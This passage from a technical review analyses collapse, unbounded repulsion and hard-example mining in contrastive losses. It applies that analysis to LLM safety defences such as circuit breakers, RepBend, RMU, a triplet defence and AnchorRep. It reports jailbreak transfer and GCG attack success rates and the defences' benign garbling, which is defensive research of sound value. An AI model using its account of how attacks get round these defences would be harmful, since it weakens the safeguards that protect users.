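Suppose a share w of the triplets in a batch are like the first one and the rest are like the second. Shrinking to half size lowers the average loss from 0.6w to 0.4w, and the loss on the correct triplets stays at zero. Below half size, further shrinking raises the loss on each correct triplet as much as it lowers the loss on each wrong one, so the average keeps falling only if more than half of the triplets are in the wrong order. An untrained network gets about half of them wrong. Mining can trigger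 collapse because selecting only hard examples can push that share far higher.

A collapsed network is easy to recognise from its loss, because every triplet costs exactly the margin and the average stays there.

Squared distances make it harder for a network to recover from collapse. The wrong triplet's loss falls from 0.84 to 0.36 when all distances are halved, a steeper drop than with plain distances. The slope of d² is 2d, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the points meet and does little to separate them once the network has nearly collapsed. This may be why Hermans and colleagues saw more collapse with squared distances.

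Scaling embeddings to length one, as FaceNet does, stops them from shrinking but not from collapsing to a single point on the sphere. InfoNCE has the same weakness. With one negative and a temperature of 0.1, the wrongly ordered triplet, whose negative is closer to the anchor than its positive, has a loss of about 3.24. Collapsing all three embeddings to a single point lowers it to log 2, or about 0.69.

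### Dimensional collapse in image networks

Once most triplets are in the right order, the negatives keep the embeddings from collapsing to a single point. The embeddings may still fail to spread over the whole space, because points can stay apart while varying along only a few directions.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found dimensional collapse in SimCLR, a standard method that applies InfoNCE to altered copies of images. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, then computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. Some of the matrix's singular values were zero.

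They give two explanations. One is that the alterations are too strong. For a network with a single linear layer W, they derived how the weights change during training:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W\,(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)$$

Here Σ₀ measures how much different images vary, and Σ₁ measures how much altered copies of the same image vary. Both are weighted by how strongly the loss acts on each pair. If different images have a variance of 1 along some direction and copies have a variance of 3, the difference is −2, and the network's weight along that direction shrinks by a factor of e², about 7, in each unit of training time. Random recolouring, for instance, can make two copies of one photograph differ more in colour than two unrelated photographs do, so the network can match copies only by ignoring colour.

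The other explanation applies even to mild alterations if the network has more than one layer. With two linear layers, a direction's strength in one layer grows at a rate proportional to its current strength there times the square of its strength in the other layer. If the two strengths are equal, the growth rate is proportional to the cube of that strength. A direction that starts at a tenth of another's strength therefore grows a thousand times more slowly, other things being equal, and stays weak. Jing and colleagues proved both results for linear networks and say that the second extends to nonlinear ones.

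SimCLR normally has a small network, the projector, between the representation and the loss, and users discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the representation collapsed when they trained without a projector, but only the projector's output collapsed when they trained with one.

*Force without transmission* (2026) tested an obvious repair, adding a loss term that rewards variation, on networks 12 and 24 layers deep that had lost rank. None of the several terms it tried restored rank in any of eight collapses, although one kind exerted about 28 times as much force as another. The collapse was caused by a weakening of the connections that carry each layer's input past that layer. The experiments left these connections weak, and even strong pressure on the representation did not overcome that.

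### Class collapse and noisy labels

The pairwise contrastive loss directly encourages class collapse because its target distance for similar items is zero. The triplet loss only requires an item to be closer to similar items than to dissimilar ones, so items in the same class can remain spread out.

Levi, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses* that this freedom disappears when labels are noisy. If each item has the correct label with a probability above one half and otherwise a random wrong one, the embedding with the lowest expected triplet loss puts each class at a single point.

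A small calculation shows where the pull comes from. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and take two photographs of Ada, one of them the anchor, and one of Ben. The other photograph of Ada serves as the positive and Ben as the negative 73% of the time. The roles are reversed 9% of the time, and otherwise the labels yield no triplet with this anchor. If Ben is farther from the anchor than the other Ada by a gap g, the expected loss with a margin of 0.2 is

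$$0.73\,\max(0,\ 0.2 - g) + 0.09\,\max(0,\ 0.2 + g)$$

The expected loss is 0.036 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.054 at a gap of 0.4. With clean labels, any gap of 0.2 or more is equally good, but with noisy labels the best gap is exactly 0.2. Every photograph of Ada must have this gap, so all of them must be equally far from the anchor, whichever photograph serves as the anchor. In n dimensions, at most n + 1 distinct points can all be the same distance from one another, so a class with more photographs than that can meet the condition only if they all share one point.

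Levi and colleagues count as noise both careless labelling and errors that arise because a network of limited capacity can't fit the data.

In a demonstration of the effect, a small network was trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, labelled only as odd or even. Digits with the same label merged into overlapping clusters, and an image's nearest neighbour showed the same digit only 42.0% of the time. Easy positive sampling uses the nearest example of the same class in the batch as the anchor's positive, so the loss no longer pulls distant examples of a class together. With this method, the figure rose to 65.8%. On the digits 6 to 9, which were not in the training data, it rose from 35.2% to 42.3%.

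A larger experiment used handwritten letters from 50 alphabets, with only the alphabet as a label. On the training data, the ordinary method found a neighbour from the right alphabet 99.9% of the time but the right letter only 70.3% of the time. With easy positives, these figures were 94.5% and 77.5%. Class collapse can therefore occur despite a near-perfect score on the training labels. It matters most where classes are varied. On photographs of birds, where classes are less varied, easy positives raised the corresponding score only from 61.5% to 61.8%.

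### What the safety losses allow

In safety training, comparing the trained model with a frozen reference model penalises collapse. If the reference model places two harmless texts 10 apart and the trained model gives both the same vector, the distances from that vector to the two reference positions add up to at least 10, wherever the vector lies. Shrinking the representations can't bring this total below 10, because the reference positions are fixed. The retain terms in RMU, circuit breakers and RepBend all penalise total collapse in this way. In the triplet defence, collapse to a single point would put every harmless state at zero distance from the harmful average, so the loss for each harmless text would be at least the benign margin of 500.

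In circuit breakers, the retain term does little to prevent total collapse in the first few training steps, because its weight starts near zero. The push term would be fully satisfied if all representations collapsed onto a single direction perpendicular to all the old harmful states, though it doesn't favour this over other perpendicular arrangements. The retain term prevents collapse later, as its weight grows.

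Harmful states have no such protection, and RMU, RepBend and the triplet defence are designed to draw them together. Simko and colleagues explain that this should prevent detailed answers to harmful requests and encourage uniform ones, such as refusals or warnings.

In the alphabet experiment, class collapse preserved which alphabet a character belonged to but erased which letter it was. In safety representation training, it preserves the fact that a request is harmful but erases what the request was about. Later layers can then refuse a request for a poison recipe but can't list the ingredients. They also lack the information needed for a more specific refusal, such as one that directs a suicidal user to a helpline.

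Neither RepBend nor the triplet defence requires complete collapse. RepBend aligns the directions of harmful states but doesn't constrain their lengths. The triplet defence has zero loss once its margin is met, so a state can remain at a distance of 200 from the harmful average without penalty, and differences of that size could still carry a lot of detail. The proof by Levi and colleagues doesn't apply directly to the triplet defence, because the negative in the harmful triplet is the text's own frozen state, so a wrong label can't swap it with the positive.

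The causes of dimensional collapse apply only partly to safety training. Strong alterations matter only for methods that train on altered copies, and CRAFT is the only safety method described so far that does. Uneven growth could affect LoRA, whose correction BA is also a product of two trained matrices. This would limit the number of directions in which the correction changes the hidden states, but the hidden states would still vary because of the original weights.

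### AnchorRep: pushing away from another model

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures on how such defences damage harmless answers. Their own defence targets transfer attacks, in which someone develops a jailbreak on one open model and uses it on another. They suspected that these attacks work because different models arrange harmful prompts in similar ways.

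To compare arrangements, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one takes the hidden states for the same N prompts, subtracts their mean and fills an N-by-N table K with the dot product of every pair. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_1)\ \mathrm{tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

The trace, tr, of a product of two such tables is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose one model puts prompts 1 and 2 at +1 and prompts 3 and 4 at −1. A second model that puts the same pairs at +5 and −5 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because scale doesn't affect CKA. A third model that groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has a CKA of 0 with both. CKA also works for models whose hidden states have different lengths, because the tables are always N by N.

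Among related models, pairs with higher CKA on harmful prompts also had higher rates of attack transfer. The rank correlation was 0.91, but it falls to 0.78 when one excluded model is added back. Between unrelated families, the correlation was −0.34, which doesn't fit the theory.

AnchorRep fine-tunes a model with LoRA to lower its CKA with a frozen model of a different family, called the anchor model. This is a different use of the word from the anchor in a triplet. For Mistral 7B, the anchor model is Qwen-1.5-7B. The full loss is

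$$L = \gamma L_{\text{CKA}} + \alpha L_{\text{refusal}} + \beta L_{\text{coherency}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{KL}} + \delta L_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the CKA. The refusal term turns harmful states toward a direction associated with refusals. The coherency term is a retain term that keeps states near their positions in the original model and gives harmless prompts five times the weight. The KL term preserves the model's predictions on harmless text, and the last term trains the model to write refusals. All the terms on hidden states use the middle-layer state of the prompt's last token.

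The training data are 30 harmful prompts, 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 borderline prompts from XSTest that sound harmful but are harmless. The CKA term uses only the harmful prompts for most models, but for Mistral it also uses the Wikipedia passages.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested 2,000 attacks developed on 20 models. Defending Mistral cut their success rate from 36% to 1.1%, and the rate was at most 1.1% on all five defended models. Attacks developed directly on the defended model succeeded more often. On Mistral, GCG and an attack on the input vectors each still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76% and 82% respectively.

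### Garbled answers to harmless prompts

A defended model can also answer harmless prompts with strings of repeated syllables. A test for refusals misses this failure, so Wertheizer and colleagues introduced the benign garble rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model answers with degenerate text. Their detector combines a trained classifier with simple rules, such as flagging an answer if a single token makes up more than a quarter of it.

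They measure the rate on the 1,320 prompts of OR-Bench Hard, all of which are borderline. One asks how to construct a fictional narrative that may resemble a deception. The rate therefore says little about everyday questions, which MT-Bench covers better:

| Defence | Garbled, Llama 3 8B | Garbled, Mistral 7B | Change in MT-Bench score (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – |
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | 22.1% | −0.18 / −0.01 |
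| Triplet defence | 28.4% | 33.6% | −0.06 / −2.36 |
| RepBend | 0.1% | 10.0% | −0.19 / −0.07 |
| RMU | 0.1% | 0.4% | +0.01 / −0.09 |
| AnchorRep | 0% | 0% | +0.11 / −0.05 |

RMU's low rate on Mistral means little, because transferred attacks still succeeded 33.9% of the time. With circuit breakers on Llama, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, which would look like less over-refusal if one counted only refusals.

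Wertheizer and colleagues retrained all four rival defences from scratch instead of using the released models. They say they followed the official recipes, but some settings differ from those published. Their circuit breakers act on layers 18 to 30, while Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. They also took the training data from WildGuardMix. The original retain set included XSTest prompts, which should help protect borderline prompts in particular.

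The triplet defence differs most. Wertheizer and colleagues list margins of 2 and 3, against 500 and 1,500 in the original paper. The released code's default settings produced only garbled answers on Mistral, so they switched to what they describe as the published settings. The resulting model scored 25.5% on MMLU, a drop of 32.3 points that left it close to chance. Simko and colleagues measured a loss of 0.01 points for their own Mistral model. The 33.6% garble rate therefore reflects a failed training run more than the method.

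The finding for circuit breakers is better supported because Wertheizer and colleagues also tested the released Mistral model, which garbled 83.1% of its answers, far more than their retrained version.

The evidence on RepBend conflicts. Simko and colleagues tested the released models on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 49.1%, and some of its answers started sensibly but turned into repeated syllables. The Mistral model's accuracy did not fall. In the retrained versions, Mistral produces garbled text and Llama almost never does. The prompts also differ, but the reversal suggests that garbling depends on the particular training run as well as on the loss function.

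AnchorRep's garble rate of 0% also depends on its training data. With one set of training settings for Mistral, Wertheizer and colleagues replaced the XSTest prompts with borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, and the rate rose from 0% to 29%. The competing methods used WildGuardMix training data, so the comparison with AnchorRep may partly reflect the choice of harmless examples.

### What happens as the repulsion grows

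Wertheizer and colleagues varied the weight γ of the CKA term on Mistral and left the other weights unchanged. CKA here compares the defended model with Qwen, the anchor model:

| Weight γ | Garbled | Change in MT-Bench score | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −0.29 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.18 | 0.0% | −1.42 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | 1.4% | −1.54 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
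| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.0% | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 0.3% | −2.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The run with γ = 0 had no CKA repulsion and garbled almost no text, although the paper's discussion cites it as a case in which CKA repulsion alone garbled text. No run in this sweep garbled much text, even at twice the chosen weight.

At the highest weight, the CKA for harmless prompts drops to 0.14, which the paper describes as a collapse of benign representations. But CKA measures whether two models arrange prompts in the same way, so it can be low even when the states are as varied as before. In the example with four prompts, the third model's states were as spread out as the first's, and the CKA was 0. If all the states were at the same point, both tables would contain only zeros and CKA would be undefined.

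Garbled answers and low CKA also occur separately. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the term that trains the model to write refusals, 17.7% of answers were garbled, although the CKA for harmless prompts was 0.94. With the strongest repulsion, the CKA was 0.14 and 0.3% of answers were garbled.

The sweep is also noisy. Each setting had one training run, and the MT-Bench score falls, recovers and falls again as the weight rises. In a longer table of the same kind, two different refusal weights have identical results in every column, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

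### Collapse or drift?

Garbled text could arise in two ways. In a metric-learning collapse, the states for harmless prompts would lose their variation, so later layers could no longer tell the prompts apart. Alternatively, the states for borderline prompts might stay as varied as before but drift, along with those for harmful prompts, into a region where later layers produce nonsense.

Most of the evidence points to drift. Circuit breakers garbled 77.1% of Llama's answers to borderline prompts but barely changed its MT-Bench score, so the damage was mostly confined to prompts that resemble harmful ones. If garbled answers and refusals don't overlap, the original model had refused more than half of the prompts that got garbled answers, so the hidden states for those prompts were probably already close to harmful ones. The circuit breaker training loss also has no term that draws states together.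 Circuit breakers commonly produce nonsense when they interrupt a harmful answer, so the same mechanism may be acting on the wrong prompts.

Wertheizer and colleagues explain garbling in a similar way. All prompts share the LoRA weights, so when training pushes the harmful states, harmless ones move too. They think the WildGuardMix prompts protected harmless text less well because those prompts were too close to the harmful training examples.

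The retrained triplet defence on Mistral is the exception, and its representations may really have collapsed. Its MMLU score fell to chance, which suggests damage throughout the representation space.

Measuring the hidden states would settle whether they collapse or only drift. Researchers could record them for ordinary, borderline and harmful prompts before and after training, then compute each group's effective rank, total variance and average distance from its old positions. Suppose the hidden states for two borderline prompts start at (3, 1) and (2, −1). Drifting to (3, 11) and (2, 9) would move each one 10 units and keep all their variance, while collapsing to (2.5, 0) would move each one only about 1.1 units and remove all of it. Distance alone would make the collapse look like the milder change. The measurements should also cover the answer's tokens, since RepBend's mathematics answers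 sometimes broke down only partway through.

Nobody seems to have published this measurement for circuit breakers, RepBend or the triplet defence. Simko and colleagues compared how far harmful states move when the text is translated or randomly capitalised, but that comparison doesn't measure their spread.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction data, then computed the effective rank of their hidden states on harmful prompts at each layer. Models fine-tuned on the examples most damaging to safety had a higher effective rank in deeper layers than models fine-tuned on the least damaging ones. This fits the idea that a safe model treats harmful requests uniformly, but it doesn't show that forcing uniformity makes a model safe.

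The closest observed case to collapse is in guard models, which judge whether text is harmful. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three of them on harmless data. In one, Granite Guardian, the distance between the harmful and harmless groups of states fell to 0.00. Its refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and it wrote incoherent text. The two groups had merged, which can happen even if the states within each group still vary. The training also had no push term.

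## Pushing apart without a limit

Representations collapse when too little keeps them apart. The opposite failure occurs when a loss keeps rewarding distance no matter how far apart the points already are. Moving the points farther apart always lowers such a loss, so it has no minimum for training to converge to.

### How hard different losses push

Take two dissimilar items whose embeddings are a distance d apart. The force between them is the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss falls for each extra unit of distance. With a margin of 2 in the last two rows, the force at four distances is:

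| Loss | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −d² | 1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| max(0, 2 − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ max(0, 2 − d)² | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss −d pushes with the same force at any distance. With −d², the force grows with the distance, so the distance grows exponentially under plain gradient descent. The other two losses stop pushing at the margin. The last row is the term for dissimilar pairs in the 2006 loss by Hadsell and colleagues.

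Once a pair meets the margin, the loss stops acting on it directly, but the pair can still move because all pairs share the network's weights and some may not have met the margin yet. Tomchak and colleagues saw this in their face experiment.

Another remedy is to limit the distance. If every embedding has length one, no two can be more than 2 apart, and −d reaches its minimum of −2 when they are at opposite points of the sphere. InfoNCE needs this limit too. If it compared vectors of any length by their dot product, then once the positive scored higher than the negative, making all the vectors longer would widen the gap between the scores and lower the loss toward zero, which it would never reach. But the force would fade quickly. With one negative and a temperature of 1, it is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

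### Cosine similarity leaves length free

Circuit breakers use cosine similarity, and their push term stops when the new harmful state is perpendicular to the old one. For a new state h′ at an angle θ to the old one, the force is

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\|h'\|}$$

and it acts at right angles to h′. It turns the state and has no component that lengthens or shortens it. The length can still change, since training adjusts weights and not the state directly.

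Making the new state longer can be an easy way to satisfy the push term. Adding a large vector perpendicular to the old state makes the new state nearly perpendicular to the old one, even though it still contains all of it. If the old state has length 1, the cosine similarity between the two is 1 divided by the new state's length, so a new state ten times as long has a similarity of only 0.1. To become exactly perpendicular, the new state would have to lose everything it had in the old direction.

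Zou and colleagues observed longer hidden states. They gave the original and defended models the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the states token by token. On Llama 3, the cosine similarities and lengths changed dramatically from layer 10 onwards, before the model had written anything itself. With a different opening, the lengths grew little at layer 10 but clearly at layer 20. The plots cover only a few example prompts, so they don't show how common the growth is or how much it varies.

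In one of the Mistral examples, where the dangerous word was spelled with hyphens, the defence took effect only after the model had begun to write. The cosine similarities fell slightly, while the lengths in later layers rose sharply. Adding a perpendicular vector can't explain this, because doubling the length that way would halve the similarity. Unless the two changes occurred at different layers, most of the growth must have been along the original direction.

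The longer a state is, the less later layers can change what it encodes. As Yousefpour and colleagues set out, each part of a layer normalises its input, computes a correction from the normalised version and adds the correction to the original input. If a state becomes ten times as long, normalising removes the extra length, so the correction stays about the same size and has about a tenth of its usual influence. This may partly explain why defended models produce nonsense when someone forces a harmful opening on them.

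So the growth may help the defence on harmful text. Zou and colleagues suggest using the changed states as an alarm that stops the model and notifies the user that the request is considered harmful. The Euclidean retain term limits such growth on harmless text.

### Losses with a minimum can fail too

Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss and zero-centred random targets as alternatives for circuit breakers, and both failed on Llama 3. Both losses have a minimum, so these failures do not clearly support margins. RMU's loss is zero when the harmful states reach their target. The other loss compares vectors of length one, so the distance cannot exceed 2.

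When the targets are centred on zero, their pulls cancel out, and the loss is bounded but flat. A state's average squared distance to the targets is 2 whichever direction it points, so training has no gradient to follow.

The reason RMU's loss failed on Llama 3 is less clear. Zou and colleagues say its target length needs extensive tuning, so the target may have been shorter than Llama's hidden states, in which case RMU does not converge. These experiments support Zou and colleagues' claim that the cosine loss is more stable than the alternatives, but they can't show what happens when a loss pushes without a limit, because none of the losses tested did.

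### RepBend's open-ended push

RepBend does have one. Its push term is −0.5 times the distance between the new and old harmful states, which corresponds to the first row of the table of forces. The retain term might be expected to hold it back, because both sets of texts pass through the same weights and moving the harmful states drags harmless ones along. Suppose the harmful states move a distance D and the harmless ones a fraction κ of that. Leaving aside the other two terms, the loss changes by

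$$\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa D - \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

If κ is 0.2, moving the harmful states by 10 lowers the loss by 4, and moving them by 100 lowers it by 40. The retain term slows the push but cannot stop it unless the harmless states move as far as the harmful ones. The balance between the two terms also depends on how the training code combines layers, because the retain term covers all layers and the push term covers only the later ones.

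The KL term limits the push better because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the model's predictions, so it can balance a push of constant strength. But it acts only when predictions on harmless text change, so it doesn't limit how far harmful states can move when those predictions stay the same. Yousefpour and colleagues found that Llama 3 complied with fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest when trained without the KL term, and that more harmful requests succeeded when the term had a large weight.

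Simko and colleagues write that RepBend's distance terms can diverge to negative infinity, so training must be stopped carefully and its settings are hard to balance. They derive this from the formula and do not present a run that diverged.

In practice, the number of training steps sets the limit. Yousefpour and colleagues tried 150, 300, 450 and 600 steps, then chose 300 for Mistral and 450 for Llama 3. For Gemma2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B, they kept the same loss weights and layers and tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps. Those two settings determine how far a loss with no limit can push representations apart, though people commonly tune them for other losses too.

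A rough calculation shows how much the number of steps and the learning rate matter. The Adam optimiser, which Yousefpour and colleagues used for the competing methods, changes each weight by about the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. If RepBend used it too, 450 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 could change a weight by about 0.0045. The largest values they tried, 600 steps at 0.0001, would allow about 0.06, or 13 times as much. A run of fixed length keeps the separation finite, but poorly chosen settings could still make it much too large.

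Moving harmful states far from their old positions also does little for safety on its own. Adding the same vector to every harmful state moves them all but leaves the differences between them unchanged. When Yousefpour and colleagues removed the term that aligns harmful states with one another and kept the push term, Llama 3 gave many more harmful responses. A small weight on the alignment term restored safety, and larger weights changed little.

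The RepBend paper also measured the average Euclidean distance between the hidden states for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The distance was larger after RepBend training than in the original model, especially in the later layers. The paper interprets this as the two kinds of prompt becoming easier to tell apart. But Euclidean distance also grows when vectors get longer, even if the angles between them stay the same, and the paper does not report the lengths. The result could reflect better separation, longer vectors or both.

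### What RepBend did to the model's abilities

In the tests by Simko and colleagues, the released RepBend version of Llama 3 lost not only 26 points on GSM8K but also nearly all of its score for written answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The RepBend team's own results show nothing of the kind:

| Test | Simko and colleagues: original | Simko and colleagues: RepBend | Yousefpour and colleagues: original | Yousefpour and colleagues: RepBend |
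|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 49.1% | 74.5% | 73.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.4% | 2.1% | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| MMLU | 63.7% | 60.3% | 65.9% | 64.9% |

Sampling error is too small to explain the disagreement on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores from Yousefpour and colleagues are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they used 200 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 49% would practically never score 73% on 200 questions. The released model may differ from the one in the paper, or the teams may have formatted the prompts differently. The teams also appear to have scored TruthfulQA answers differently, since even the original model's results are 14 points apart.

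The damage that Simko and colleagues found is mostly in tests where the model has to write. On the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, where the model only rates given answers, the RepBend model scored higher than the original (41.0% against 36.2% on one, 60.1% against 51.7% on the other). It also improved on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge but lost some of its ability to write long, coherent answers.

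An unlimited push could cause this damage, but so could other things. The RepBend version of Mistral was trained with the same push term, and Simko and colleagues found it nearly unharmed: its GSM8K accuracy went from 41.8% to 42.2%, and its score for written TruthfulQA answers from 54.2% to 50.3%. Mistral trained for fewer steps than Llama, which is consistent with a longer push doing more damage, but comparing the two is a poor test because they also differ in architecture and earlier training.

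Neither team reports how far the harmless and harmful states had moved by the end of training, which would be the direct evidence. Simko and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to the defence objective, a broader diagnosis than a missing margin.

### Does a margin help?

The closest thing to a test is an ablation in which Simko and colleagues modified their triplet defence by removing the distance between harmless states and the harmful average. The resulting version, A2, resembles RepBend with a margin. It pulls new harmful states toward their average, pushes them away from their old positions and keeps harmless states in place.

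A2 scored 73.8% on GSM8K, 45.3% for written answers on TruthfulQA and 63.8% on MMLU, all close to the original model's scores.

A2 also resisted attacks on its input embeddings better than RepBend according to StrongREJECT, which counted 7.3% of the attacks as successful against A2 and 39.0% against RepBend. HarmBench's classifier ranked them the other way, at 78.0% for A2 and 73.2% for RepBend. The two were nearly level under the GCG attack. Both judges counted one success against A2, and against RepBend HarmBench's classifier counted two and StrongREJECT counted none. Simko and colleagues write that A2 does better across all attacks, which is true of the average over the six embedding settings but not of each of these results.

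The two methods differ in much more than the margin. A2 mixes Euclidean and cosine distance, uses a different pull toward the other harmful states, and was trained on a different sample of data. RepBend also gives its KL term a weight of 0.3 and its push term 0.5, a ratio of 0.6, while the triplet settings use 0.9 and 0.4, a ratio of 2.25. The KL term directly protects what the model writes on harmless text, so making it nearly four times as strong relative to the push might have preserved the mathematics scores even without a margin.

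Of A2's two margins, only the larger can have an effect. Its harmless half is

$$\max\left(0,\ d(h'_b, h_b) + 500\right)$$

A distance is never negative, so this expression never falls below 500. The margin therefore adds a constant to the loss and leaves the gradient unchanged. The margin matters in the full triplet defence because that loss also subtracts a distance.

The harmful half of the loss has a margin of 1,500, so it can reach zero. Until a harmful text meets the margin, however, its gradient is the same as it would be without one. If no harmful text ever reaches 1,500, training is identical to training with a margin of 15,000. Whether the margin limited training therefore depends on whether any harmful text reached it, which Simko and colleagues do not report.

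Nor do they explain how they combine distances across tokens and layers, which determines what 1,500 means. Suppose a harmful text has 200 tokens and the loss covers layers 20 to 31, which makes 2,400 hidden states. Suppose also that all of them move equally far and end up at the harmful average. Ignoring the small cosine part and counting Euclidean distance at full weight, each state would have to move this far to meet the margin:

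| How the distances are combined | Movement of each state | Typical change in each of its 4,096 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Added up | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Measured as one long vector | 31 | 0.5 |
| Averaged | 1,500 | 23 |

The margin could be easy or very hard for training to meet, and the documentation that Simko and colleagues published with their code does not settle which. According to that documentation, they built the triplet loss inside the code for *Representation Bending* (RepBend), by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues. That code lets the user include only the last token of the request, the whole request, the answer, or the request and answer together. With only the last token, there would be 12 states per text instead of 2,400.

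One published measurement comes close to showing how far these defences push harmful states. To see whether their defence carries over to translated or randomly capitalised requests, Simko and colleagues divided how far the altered request's states had moved by how far the plain request's states had moved. In Euclidean distance, the worst ratio for each request averaged 0.78 for A2 and 0.70 for RepBend. They published only these ratios, not the underlying distances, which would show how far each defence had pushed the harmful states.

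A margin also doesn't guarantee a working model. When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the triplet defence on Mistral, the model dropped to chance on MMLU even though the defence had margins.

A2 trained at the same learning rate as RepBend on Llama 3 but for 1,100 steps, more than twice as many. If its harmful states reached the margin, the margin may have prevented damage from the longer training. If they never reached it, A2 pushed without a limit throughout and still kept its abilities, and training without the margin would have produced the same model.

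## Choosing hard examples

Once an example meets the margin, it stops contributing to the loss, and late in training most examples meet it. What the network still learns then depends on which examples the training procedure picks. Easy examples waste computation, but the hardest ones have made some networks collapse. Researchers have disagreed about how hard the examples should be.

### Easy, semi-hard and hard negatives

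Take an anchor whose positive lies 0.6 away, and use plain distances with a margin of 0.2. The negative's distance from the anchor then determines the loss:

| Negative | Distance from the anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 or more | 0 |
| Semi-hard | between 0.6 and 0.8 | between 0 and 0.2 |
| Hard | less than 0.6 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |

A semi-hard negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. FaceNet applies its margin of 0.2 to squared distances, so for a positive at distance 0.6, the semi-hard band runs from 0.6 to about 0.75. With unsquared distances, it would extend to 0.8.

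How hard a photograph is as a negative depends on the anchor and positive it is paired with. The negative at 0.7 is semi-hard in this example, but it would be easy if the positive were at 0.4 and hard if the positive were at 0.9. Its difficulty also changes as the network learns.

Random selection ignores distances, so it soon yields almost only easy negatives. Offline mining computes embeddings for a large part of the dataset, picks the hardest triplets and trains on those. This is slow, and in experiments by Hermans and colleagues it lengthened training from 7 hours to 20.

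Batch-hard selection, which they proposed instead, looks for hard examples only within the current batch. Each batch contains P people with K photographs each, and every photograph serves once as the anchor, with its farthest positive and its nearest negative:

$$L = \sum_a \max\left(0,\ m + \max_p d(a,p) - \min_n d(a,n)\right)$$

In a batch of 32 people with 4 photographs each, an anchor has 3 positives and 124 negatives. The batch contains 47,616 possible triplets, and batch-hard selection keeps 128 of them.

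FaceNet's semi-hard selection also works within a batch, but its batches are much larger, with about 1,800 faces, including around 40 of each chosen person. It uses every pair of photographs of the same person as anchor and positive, and selects a negative that is close to the anchor but farther away than the positive. Distance-weighted selection, from Wu and colleagues, draws negatives at random, with weights that correct for most of them lying at nearly the same distance from the anchor.

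### A failure and a success with the hardest negatives

Schroff and colleagues introduced semi-hard selection because the hardest negatives could make FaceNet collapse early in training. They describe the collapsed network as mapping every face to the zero vector. FaceNet's embeddings all have length one, so the collapsed network must have mapped every face to the same point on the unit sphere. They report no figures for these runs.

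Two years later, Hermans and colleagues trained with the hardest examples in each batch and got better results than with any other selection method they tried. They used images of 475 pedestrians for training and 150 others for validation. Their score, mean average precision, is higher the closer all images of the right person come to the top of the search results:

| Selection | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 |
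|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Offline, hardest | 16.6 | 61.4 | 32.0 | 41.5 |
| All triplets in the batch | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| All triplets in the batch with nonzero loss | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Batch-hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 |

In the offline row, training ran into much the same trouble as FaceNet's. With a margin of 0.2, offline mining nearly matched the batch methods, but with margins of 0.1 and 0.5 training got stuck and did worse than with random triplets. Hermans and colleagues found it safe to use the hardest examples from a small pool, but both teams found the hardest examples from a large pool unreliable, so they disagree less than it seems.

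Their explanation is that the hardest examples in a small batch are only moderately hard compared with the whole dataset. The nearest of 124 random negatives is typically closer than about 99.2% of all negatives. The nearest of FaceNet's roughly 1,760 is closer than about 99.94%, in the range where outliers and mislabelled faces are found.

The table also suggests that picking the single hardest triplet matters less than leaving out the easy ones. Averaging over all triplets with nonzero loss comes within two points of batch-hard selection at every margin and slightly beats it at a margin of 1.0.

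The two systems differ in more than batch size. FaceNet uses squared distances and scales its embeddings to length one, while Hermans and colleagues do neither, and the datasets also differ. Any of these differences could have contributed to FaceNet's collapse. Squared distances are a plausible contributor because Hermans and colleagues saw more collapse with them in early trials, though without a side-by-side comparison.

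Batch-hard selection is still used. *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) applies it to recognising people filmed from above, a view in which many look alike.

### How a hard triplet can pull the wrong way

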